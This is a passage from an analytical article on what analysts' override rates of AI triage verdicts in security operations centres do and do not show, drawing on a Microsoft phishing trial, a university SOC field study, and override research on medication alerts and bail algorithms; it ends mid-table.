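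Lapses of attention may account for many of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and recorded how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If analysts behave similarly, some of the wrong verdicts they accept have little to do with trust in the AI.

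*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward.

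An accurate AI makes its remaining errors harder to catch because it gives analysts a reason to check less and makes wrong verdicts rarer. People are more likely to miss rare targets, but the research on this mostly concerns images that people search in seconds. It may not apply to alert investigations, which can take many minutes and follow a written procedure.

### The Microsoft trial

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and randomly assigned them to three groups:

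- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59 people) saw emails in the same kind of order as the aware group, but without the verdicts or any sign that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and could not change an answer later. For each email, they had a folder containing a screenshot, the text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and any attachments in a safe form.

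The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found that 11 were malicious and 82 were not. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, leaving no mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono added seeded errors (verdicts known to be wrong) to the queue. To create a wrong benign verdict, he took a malicious email, changed its verdict and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a real one. He made ten wrong benign verdicts this way and five wrong malicious ones.

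Every queue contained 20 benign and five malicious verdicts from the agent, with one wrong verdict of each kind. The aware group's instructions accurately stated that about 95% of the benign verdicts and 80% of the malicious verdicts were correct.

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one. Bono ranked them by multiplying their percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed. The top tenth received $85, the next tenth $70 and the tenth after that $55. Everyone else who made a good-faith effort received $35. He excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%.

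The results below compare the aware group with the control group, which never saw the verdicts. The control column therefore shows how people judged the same kinds of email on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, wrong | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Benign, correct | Judged the email harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
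| Malicious, wrong | Judged a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious, correct | Judged the email malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |

A benign verdict made analysts more likely to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. Each person saw only one wrong benign verdict, so the percentages in the first row represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference is 12 to 46 points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

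The differences on malicious verdicts were not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" these verdicts, and points out that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But each person saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. The extra time is also weak evidence, because the aware group saw the emails labelled malicious at the start of the queue, when an unfamiliar task usually takes longest.

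### The trial's override rate

The trial gives all three quantities in the override equation. The verdict error rate, e, was 5% by design. The aware group caught 54% of the wrong benign verdicts (d) and overrode 14% of the correct ones (f). The rest is arithmetic from Bono's published percentages.

For each queue of 20 benign verdicts, the aware group made an average of 0.54 right overrides and 19 × 0.14 = 2.66 mistaken ones. That is 3.2 overrides, or an R of 16%, and about one in six was right. The control group did not see the verdicts, but its decisions disagreed with an average of 7.5 of the 20, or 37%. About one in nine of these disagreements was right.

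Analysts in the aware group disagreed with the AI less than half as often as those in the control group, mostly because they mistook fewer harmless emails for attacks. But they also missed 46% of the wrong benign verdicts, compared with 17% in the control group. This barely affects R, because only one verdict in 20 was wrong. If the aware group had caught wrong verdicts as often as the control group did, its override rate would have been 17% or 18% instead of 16%.

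The trial also shows how much a visible verdict can lower f. Analysts treated 35% of the harmless emails as threats without the AI and 14% with it. The rate without the AI was somewhat higher than the 20–30% in the *SIR-Bench* baseline. Even 14% is high for a SOC, perhaps partly because the analysts were judging another company's mail and didn't know what was normal there.

### Bias or sensible use of information?

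An analyst who knows that 95% of benign verdicts are correct should take a benign verdict into account when judging an email. But it is hard to tell an analyst who gives the verdict its proper weight from one who has stopped thinking about the email.

One standard is the trial's scoring, which gives four points for calling an attack malicious and one point for calling a harmless email harmless. Calling an email malicious therefore scores higher on average only when the chance of an attack is above 20%. In the control group's queue, 20% of the emails were malicious, so the average email was right at that threshold. An email with a benign verdict had only a 5% chance of being malicious, so the analyst needed clear signs of an attack before reversing the verdict. Someone who used the verdict sensibly would therefore raise fewer false alarms and miss more attacks, which is the pattern in the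 results.

The next table shows the average result of three policies for the 20 emails with benign verdicts. The first policy is hypothetical, and the other two are based on the trial's percentages.

| Policy | Attacks missed | False alarms | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every benign verdict unread | 1.00 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Review with the verdict visible (aware group) | 0.46 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Review without the verdict (control group) | 0.17 | 6.7 | 15.7 |

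By the trial's own standard, the aware group did better than the control group, and accepting every benign verdict unread would have done slightly better still. Across the whole queue, a participant who accepted all 25 verdicts would have scored 35 out of 40 points, while the aware group averaged about 33 and the control group about 29. That participant would also have finished almost at once, and the contest rewarded speed. By that standard, the aware group relied on the AI too little.

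The answer changes if missed attacks count for more. Compared with the control group, the aware group missed 0.29 more attacks per queue and raised 3.99 fewer false alarms. Its policy is worse than the control group's when one missed attack counts for more than 3.99 ÷ 0.29, or about 14, false alarms. Accepting every verdict unread stops being the best policy at a much lower ratio, about 5.

A SOC can put its own figures into this calculation. If a false alarm takes half an hour to investigate, 14 of them take seven hours. A missed phishing email that leads to a stolen password could easily do more harm than the loss of those seven hours, although many missed phishing emails do no harm because the recipient never opens the link. But the break-even point rises as the AI improves, so a catch rate that would be unacceptable with a poor model may be reasonable with a very good one. With e at 0.5%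 instead of 5%, and the same differences between the groups, relying on the AI would remain the better policy until a missed attack was as harmful as about 144 false alarms.

Automation bias concerns whether people checked the evidence adequately, which these results don't show, because two people can accept the same verdict after very different amounts of checking. The average times suggest that the aware group did look at the harmless emails. Its members spent about 1.8 minutes on each, compared with 2.4 in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they add up to the reported total for the queue only if they are minutes.) A few analysts could still have barely looked without changing the average much, and the published results do not give the time spent on the wrong benign verdicts separately.

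The evidence was good enough to recognise the attacks, since 83% of the control group did so from the same files without seeing the wrong benign verdicts. Some people in the aware group would probably have recognised these attacks too if they had not seen the verdicts. The wrong verdicts therefore did harm on those emails, even if relying on verdicts was a sensible policy overall. Signal detection analysis can help to separate a change in how much evidence people demand from a loss of ability to tell attacks from harmless emails.

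The trial also complicates Tilbury and Flowerday's advice to tell analysts how reliable a tool is. The aware group had accurate information about the agent's reliability. This may have kept analysts from relying on the agent even more, but it also gave them a good reason to accept any particular benign verdict.

### When nobody reviews the benign verdicts

In the product's normal workflow, analysts see only the emails that the agent labels malicious. Bono simulated this by combining the aware group's decisions on those emails with the agent's decisions on the rest. He then compared the combined recall (the share of all malicious emails identified) with the control group's.

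| Agent's accuracy | Recall, control group | Recall, simulated workflow | Difference adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, as on the 93 real emails | 79% | 88% | +13 points (p = 0.045) |
| Precision and recall of 80%, as in the seeded queue | 79% | 70% | −4 points (p = 0.497) |

If the agent misses nothing, the workflow is better than manual review. In that case, analysts also identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer had to read the harmless ones. If the agent misses one attack in five, recall is nine points lower than with manual review before the adjustment and four points lower after it. Bono treats this as no loss of protection because the difference was not statistically significant. But the difference could be real and the trial too small to confirm it, and one of his research questions was whether recall would stay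 within about three points of manual review.

Recall was 70% because the agent passed 80% of the attacks on to the analysts, who confirmed 88% of those. If the aware group's decisions on the benign verdicts had also counted, the group would have caught 54% of the remaining 20%, and recall would have been about 81%.

That makes it hard to accept Bono's conclusion that reviewing benign verdicts offers minimal protection because analysts are likely to agree with the agent. Analysts agreed with almost half of the wrong verdicts but caught the rest, which increased recall by 11 points. On average, each analyst spent roughly 36 minutes on 20 emails and raised 2.7 false alarms. Whether a SOC should accept that extra work for the added recall is a separate question, which belongs with the checks discussed later.

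### Other explanations for the difference

The order of the emails could account for part of the 29-point gap. In the control group, the attacks were scattered through the queue and made up a fifth of it. In the aware group, four of the five attacks came in the first five positions, and the last was somewhere among the next 20 emails, the other 19 of which were harmless. An analyst had probably read many harmless emails in a row before reaching it. Even without the agent's verdict, the low-prevalence effect might make people miss more attacks under those conditions.

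The blind group could have shown whether the verdicts or the order of the emails caused the misses, because its members saw the emails in the same kind of order but without the verdicts. If they missed about 17% of the attacks that had wrong benign verdicts, the verdicts would be the cause, and if they missed about 46%, the order would be. Bono does not report this figure. He uses the blind group to divide up the gain in productivity, and attributes 78–87% of it to sorting and filtering and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

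The seeded errors were also artificial. The agent had classified the underlying emails correctly, so they may have been easier to recognise than the attacks it misclassifies in practice, and analysts working alone might miss more than 17% of those attacks. The borrowed explanations could have made the errors harder or easier to notice. Bono made sure they contained no obvious contradictions, whereas an AI's explanation of a real mistake might cite a detail that reveals the error. But the AI's explanation might also give a specific and persuasive reason that a borrowed one could not.

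Bono works for Microsoft and was testing its product. His results on wrong benign verdicts reflect poorly on analysts who work with the agent, but they support Microsoft's existing practice of closing benign verdicts automatically. The trial was also a single session with people new to the agent. Analysts could grow complacent after months of correct verdicts, or they could learn which kinds of email the agent gets wrong.

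### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An assistant can also help analysts without giving them a verdict to accept. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that selects the evidence most relevant to an alert. It shows which measurements count for and against each possible classification, but doesn't recommend a classification. The tool learned how to select evidence by training on the records of simulated analysts, which were software agents trained to classify network traffic.

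The researchers tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified 12 alerts, four in each of three conditions. In the first they saw all the evidence, in the second they saw only ContextBuddy's selection, and in the third they started from that selection and could change it. In each set of four, an automated detector had correctly classified one attack and one harmless event, flagged one harmless event as an attack (a false positive), and missed one attack (a false negative).

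| | All the evidence | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection that users could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on the detector's false negatives | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Correct on the detector's false positives | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate with ContextBuddy's selection than with all the evidence (p = 0.008), and they worked faster. But little of the improvement came from missed attacks. Participants gave 45 correct answers out of 52 with the selection, compared with 34 with all the evidence, and seven of the 11 extra correct answers were on the false positives. On the false negatives, the number who answered correctly rose from 11 to 12 out of 13.

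When participants could change ContextBuddy's selection, only eight of the 13 recognised the missed attack. Participants said the selection conflicted with the full evidence on the difficult alerts, and some followed the tool while others trusted their own reading. The result may also reflect fatigue or harder alerts, because this condition always came last and used the same four alerts.

The ContextBuddy study can't show whether hiding the verdict would have prevented the misses in Microsoft's trial. When the researchers ran ContextBuddy on its own, it classified all three of the detector's false negatives correctly, so the evidence it selected probably pointed participants towards the attack, whereas Microsoft's seeded explanations pointed analysts away from it. The ContextBuddy participants also had little experience and saw only one false negative in each condition.

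Another option is to delay the AI's recommendation so that analysts have to form their own view first. Singh and colleagues cite research in which measures like this reduced over-reliance, but they warn that experienced analysts may then rely on the AI too little. If a SOC delayed the AI's verdicts, its override rate might therefore rise because analysts were catching more attacks, or because they were reversing more correct verdicts.

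## Does a high rate mean that the model is poor?

Analysts may override an AI often because its verdicts are poor, but they may also have information it lacks, apply a different standard of caution or make mistakes. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions treats a high rate as a sign of drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions change) or poor fit. It considers a model probably untuned if analysts override more than 40% of its recommendations, and above 50% it tells teams to involve the security chief and the procurement department, but it offers no evidence for either threshold.

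The override rate counts every ticket on which the analyst's action differed from the AI's recommendation, in either direction. When attacks are rare, a high reversal rate on malicious verdicts is much better evidence of a poor model than a high rate on benign ones. A poor model can easily be wrong about most of the alerts it calls malicious, but even its benign verdicts are almost all correct, so if analysts reversed 40% of those, nearly all the reversals would be mistakes.

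### Why analysts reverse reasonable verdicts

An AI judges an alert from the data it can access. If it calls an accountant's login from Brazil malicious but the analyst knows the accountant is on holiday there, the analyst is right to override it, even though the AI interpreted the logs sensibly. A better model might well give the same verdict from the same logs, but access to the staff holiday calendar would probably change it.

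Two people can also agree about the evidence and still disagree about how much suspicion justifies action. Their threshold may depend on what happens to them if they are wrong. In some American courts, an algorithm recommends whether a judge should release or detain a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the election, and that their behavior returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The override rate on recommendations to detain therefore depended on the timing of elections as well as on the algorithm.

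Some alerts support more than one reasonable answer. Two of Ghifiardi and Rachman's analysts, for example, escalated 62% and 17% of the same alerts. If their agreement were no better than chance, they would disagree on about 58% of the alerts, so the second analyst would override most verdicts from an AI that copied the first analyst perfectly. Careful analysts would differ less than these hurried ones, but a team still needs to know how often its analysts disagree with one another before it can call their override rate high.

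Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it performs better than the person using it, can also raise the rate. An analyst who has seen the AI make an embarrassing mistake may start reversing correct verdicts. But analysts also misjudge alerts without this aversion. In Microsoft's trial, people who never saw the agent's verdicts still judged that 35% of the emails it had correctly cleared were malicious. If a ticket records only the AI's verdict and the analyst's final decision, a reader can't tell whether aversion or misjudgment caused the override.

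### A field study in a university SOC

Several of these causes appear in the records of a working SOC. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC, where most analysts are students who work 10 to 20 hours a week. Two doctoral researchers joined as first-line analysts and built an AI companion around the work they saw.

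Given a ticket, the companion looks up external addresses in threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal computer involved and identifies its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Its tools can only read data, so it can't close a ticket or block an address. It ran on models small enough for a single machine inside the SOC, mostly a 30-billion-parameter model, and its results may not carry over to larger commercial models.

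For the last four months, the researchers offered the companion to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to use it on. They compared its draft with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of those tickets. The comparison measures disagreement but can't establish who was right, because the analysts had read the AI's draft before they decided and nobody independently investigated the alerts again.

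The same tickets give three rejection rates:

| What the analyst rejected | Tickets | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the draft | 10 | 9% |
| The verdict | 36 | 33% |
| The recommended action | 34 | 31% |

A manager could call any of these the companion's override rate. Analysts nearly always use the text it writes, but they correct its verdict on one ticket in three.

The analysts often kept the AI's investigation while rejecting its conclusion. The median similarity between the AI's draft and the final report was 97% when the analyst kept the recommended action, 94% when the analyst deleted it, and 68% when the AI and the analyst reached opposite verdicts. A report rewritten from scratch scores about 50% on this scale.

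The text score also depended on the report's layout. Median similarity was 70% under the original default instructions. The researchers wrote new instructions that changed only the layout, and the median was 94% on the 15 tickets that used them. Analysts chose which instructions to use, so the tickets may have differed in other ways, but a score that can rise this much with a new layout is a doubtful measure of the model's judgement.

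### Which verdicts the analysts changed

The next table compares the AI's verdicts with the analysts'. Banstola and colleagues report some of these counts, and the others follow from their totals.

| AI's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

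Of the 36 disagreements, 28 were on tickets where the AI's verdict was "uncertain", so the analyst had nothing to reverse. Analysts changed 8 of the 68 firm verdicts, or 12%, and 7 of those 8 changes were outright reversals.

In all seven reversals, the AI labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers consider only one a clear error by the AI. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such services, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The AI treated that sample as if it had been found on the computer.

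The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched a signature for malware control messages but came from a large cloud provider's address with no bad reputation. The AI gave more weight to the signature, while the analysts closed the tickets because the traffic hadn't got through. Both could be right, since the traffic may have been a real attack attempt that needed no response. Whether a SOC would blame the analysts or the AI for these four disagreements depends on whether it counts failed attempts as attacks. The researchers were also judging a tool they had built, and an outsider might have found more than one clear error.

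Local knowledge explains many of the changes to "uncertain" verdicts. Of the 26 that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule that detects a type of Cloudflare tunnel. These tunnels make a computer reachable from the internet without opening the firewall to it. They look odd on most corporate networks, but students at this university run their own devices and often set them up. The AI had no way to look up how common the tunnels were, and Banstola and colleagues attribute the problem to this missing prior rather than to faulty reasoning.

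If the AI had labelled those 15 alerts benign, the share of rejected verdicts would have fallen from 33% to 19%. Adding a sentence of local context to its instructions might have been enough to achieve this. Tech Jacks Solutions would have been right to suspect a poor fit with the environment, but a manager who replaced the model with a better one could have ended up with the same gap in knowledge.

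This doesn't make the 15 closures correct. According to a sample ticket from the same rule, attackers use these tunnels to control computers they have broken into. An attacker's tunnel could look much like a student's, and an analyst who closed tickets because tunnels are common would probably close the attacker's too.

Analysts deleted the recommended actions from 24 tickets with an "uncertain" verdict and 10 with a "malicious" one. In two of those 10, the analyst kept the malicious verdict and removed the action because the SOC had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. Software that compared only the recommended and final actions would wrongly record these two tickets as disagreements.

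A model can also make serious errors that don't change its verdict. On one ticket, the AI cited a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

### The benign verdicts that nobody reversed

R counts only reversals of benign verdicts, and by that definition the companion's override rate was zero. Analysts closed exactly two tickets with a more serious verdict than the AI's, and the published totals show that the AI had called both uncertain. Of the 40 uncertain tickets, 26 ended as benign and 12 stayed uncertain, which leaves the two that analysts made more serious.

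By the rule of three, no reversals in 38 verdicts is compatible with an R of up to about 8%. This limit is optimistic because it assumes a random sample of independent decisions, whereas here the analysts chose the tickets and three people made most of the decisions.

The absence of correct overrides among the 38 benign verdicts is little evidence that those verdicts were right. If 5% of such verdicts were wrong and analysts caught 54% of the wrong ones, the rate in Microsoft's trial, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing no correct overrides.

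It does suggest that these analysts rarely reversed correct benign verdicts. If they had reversed them 14% of the time, as the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in Microsoft's trial did, the chance of seeing no reversals would have been below 1%. They may have done better because they knew their own network. They may also have welcomed a benign draft because it let them close the ticket at once.

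### Medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied override rates since at least 2000. Their prescribing software warns doctors about dangers such as allergies, drug interactions and high doses, and a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway has overridden the alert. The risk is therefore the opposite of that in R. An analyst who wrongly overrides a benign verdict wastes time on a harmless alert, but a doctor who wrongly overrides an alert ignores a valid warning. The closest equivalent in a SOC is closing an alert that the AI labelled malicious, as analysts did seven times at the university.

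*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In the studies that assessed whether overrides were appropriate, pharmacists, physicians or other reviewers usually compared patients' records with agreed criteria, and they approved of between 29% and 100% of the overrides. The range was wider for individual types of alert, such as drug interactions, where it was 0% to 95%.

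The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors dismissed useful warnings or ones they didn't need. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, outpatient prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. This suggests that the allergy rate mostly reflects unnecessary alerts, while the kidney rate mostly reflects prescribers' mistakes.

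*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) looks more closely at kidney alerts. Prescribers in 36 primary care practices received 4,120 of these alerts over three years and overrode 78% of them. The researchers sampled 289 overrides from prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, and judged 85 of them (29%) appropriate. That is well above the 12% in Nanji's study, although Nanji worked on both studies and both covered outpatients in the same years. The share judged appropriate evidently depends on the sample and the criteria.

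Cho and colleagues also compared frequent and less frequent overriders. The first group overrode 95% of their alerts and the second 79%, but reviewers approved of similar shares of their overrides (28% and 32%). The samples were too small to rule out a difference in approval of about ten percentage points, but there is no sign that the frequent overriders simply received worse alerts. Prescribers most often justified an override by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but reviewers accepted only about a third of the overrides that cited this reason.

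The override rate can change with the mix of users and cases even when the software stays the same. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports on 102,887 alerts from one system in a South Korean emergency department, where doctors overrode 64% of them. Trainee doctors overrode 64% and senior faculty 56%. The rate was 69% for the least urgent patients and 57% for the most urgent, and it ranged from 49% for patients with nausea or vomiting to 86% for those with cuts. The study didn't assess whether the overrides were right. A hospital that treated more cuts one month could see its override rate rise without any change in the software or the doctors, and a SOC's rate could likewise change with its mix of alerts.

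### Judging overrides by their results

An outcome test checks whether people who override more often get better results on comparable cases. It can work without an expert review of every override, and economists have used it to study how managers and judges respond to algorithms.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, then divided the number of exceptions in each applicant pool by the maximum possible for that pool. The average exception rate was 22%.

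Their mathematical model explains why this rate is ambiguous. Suppose an applicant's value to the company is a, and b is some quality that appeals to the manager but doesn't help the company. The manager chooses as if the applicant were worth

(1 − k)·a + k·b

where k measures the manager's bias or mistaken beliefs. The manager can't observe a directly, but gets a rough idea of it from the test and from private information such as an interview. A manager with better private information makes more exceptions, and so does a manager with a higher k. The number of exceptions can't separate the two, but the quality of the people hired can. Without bias, managers depart from the test only when they know something useful, so their exceptions should improve the results.

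Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. Staff turnover was expensive for these companies. In a smaller set of workers, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The test depends on managers having similar applicants to choose from. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would appear to have passed them over. As a check, they looked at higher-rated applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month, and found that they stayed about 12–14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired first, though that estimate was imprecise. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often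 made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken, but warn that some managers may have valuable information and that discretion may be more valuable in complex jobs. Triage is arguably more complex than the work in their study.

### Separating caution from skill

Comparing people who override often with people who rarely do is less reliable when they differ in how cautious they are. A judge might override an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she would detain more people in general. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, devised a way to separate these reasons, using data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city.

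The judges had to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. They overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, but the rate was 12% when it recommended release and 54% when it recommended detention. The researchers compared each judge with an imaginary court that released the same proportion of defendants by taking those with the lowest risk scores:

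difference = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm at the same release rate

If the judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release fewer, the difference is zero. A positive difference means her choices of whom to release are worse than the algorithm's, and a negative one means they are better.

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if a judge had released them. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all or none of those defendants would have misbehaved. To narrow this range, they relied on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the more lenient judges released people whom stricter ones would have detained. The researchers measured how misconduct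 changed with the release rate and extended the trend to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below a given risk score.

"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" estimates that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

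The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court could not have identified its best or worst judges by counting overrides. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Analysts might react the same way after an attack gets past the SOC, which would raise R for reasons unrelated to the AI.

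### What a SOC would need to copy the method

A SOC could apply this comparison to the benign verdicts its analysts review. In the earlier invented example, the analysts in each SOC reversed about 95 benign verdicts, catching 45 attacks in SOC A and five in SOC B. Suppose the AI alone had reopened the 95 verdicts in which it had the least confidence, and 20 of them were attacks. SOC A's analysts would have done better than the AI, and SOC B's would have done worse. Because the analysts and the AI are compared on the same number of reopened alerts, a more cautious analyst gains no advantage by reopening more.

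To make this comparison, the SOC would need a confidence score detailed enough to rank the AI's verdicts. It would also have to assign alerts at random, or at least show that analysts on the same shift receive a similar mix of alerts. Otherwise an analyst who handles the hardest cases could appear to be the worst. The university's records couldn't support the method, because the analysts chose their own tickets.

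The analysts must also share a goal that the SOC can measure. Bail judges in the study had one legal objective, but a SOC has to weigh missed attacks against wasted time and decide whether a blocked attempt counts as an attack. Two equally skilled analysts could receive different skill scores because their priorities differ.

Missing outcomes are a problem for SOCs too, but a SOC that has kept its logs can investigate a random sample of closed alerts, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

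The rarity of wrong verdicts may be the hardest problem. About one in six of the released defendants in the bail study committed some form of misconduct, so the researchers had thousands of cases to learn from. An analyst who reviews 200 benign verdicts a week reviews about 10,000 a year. If 0.5% of them are wrong, the analyst has 50 chances to catch a mistake, which is enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 50%. If 0.05% are wrong, there are only five chances. An analyst with a 90% catch rate would catch four or five of those attacks and one with a 50% rate would catch two or three, a difference that could easily be luck. A SOC with a very accurate model would need to combine several years of data, or compare large groups of analysts instead of individuals.

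## Does the rate measure how far analysts trust the AI?

The override rate measures how often analysts reverse the AI's verdicts, which depends only partly on how far they trust it. Analysts may accept verdicts from an AI they distrust because they have no time to check them, or reverse a verdict from one they trust because they have information it lacked. A team has to ask analysts to find out how far they trust the AI. To judge whether they rely on it sensibly, the team also needs to know which verdicts were right and, ideally, how the analysts assessed the alerts before seeing the verdicts.

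### Trust and reliance

The usual starting point is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as closing an alert because the AI labelled it benign. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload and the effort of checking also affect reliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

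Suppose an analyst has 80 alerts left and an hour to clear them. She thinks the AI is unreliable on foreign logins, but she accepts all 80 benign verdicts because 45 seconds is too short to check one. Her colleague on the next shift trusts the AI, but he reverses two of its benign verdicts because they concern an account that the company retired last week, information the AI had no access to. A manager who ranked the two analysts by override rate would wrongly conclude that she trusts the AI more than he does.

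An experiment shows that people with similar attitudes can behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

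The cadets and the public scored almost the same on average on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for the cadets, and a participant's trust score did not significantly predict these mistakes. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them, though the experiment can't establish this. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

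### Calibrated confidence

"Calibrated" has another meaning when it describes a model. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. A calibrated model helps analysts decide which verdicts to doubt, but they can still ignore its confidence or misjudge how to act on it. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no new data, accordingly lists the model's calibration error and the override rate as separate measures.

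What an analyst should do with a given level of confidence depends on the cost of each mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, write C_FN for the cost of missing an attack and C_FP for the cost of investigating a harmless alert. If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The two are equal at

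t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

and above this threshold it is cheaper to escalate. If a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst should then investigate an alert even when a calibrated model is 90% confident that it is harmless, because the remaining 10% is above the threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this on a public set of labelled network traffic, using fixed rules in place of analysts. They report that showing uncalibrated confidence increased missed attacks, while calibrated confidence combined with the cost-based threshold greatly reduced total costs. But the rule for uncalibrated confidence escalated alerts only at 70% or above, and the baseline rule escalated them at 50%, so the first rule could not have missed fewer attacks. The simulation illustrates the value of a sensible threshold, but it can't show how analysts respond to a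 confidence display.

The link between the AI's confidence and its errors is a good reason to tabulate overrides by confidence. In this invented example, two SOCs each review 1,000 benign verdicts from the same calibrated model and override 50 of them, so R is 5% in both.

| AI's confidence | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Overrides in SOC D | Overrides in SOC E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 8 (1%) | 40 (5%) |
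| 90% | 150 | 15 | 20 (13%) | 8 (5%) |
| 70% | 50 | 15 | 22 (44%) | 2 (4%) |

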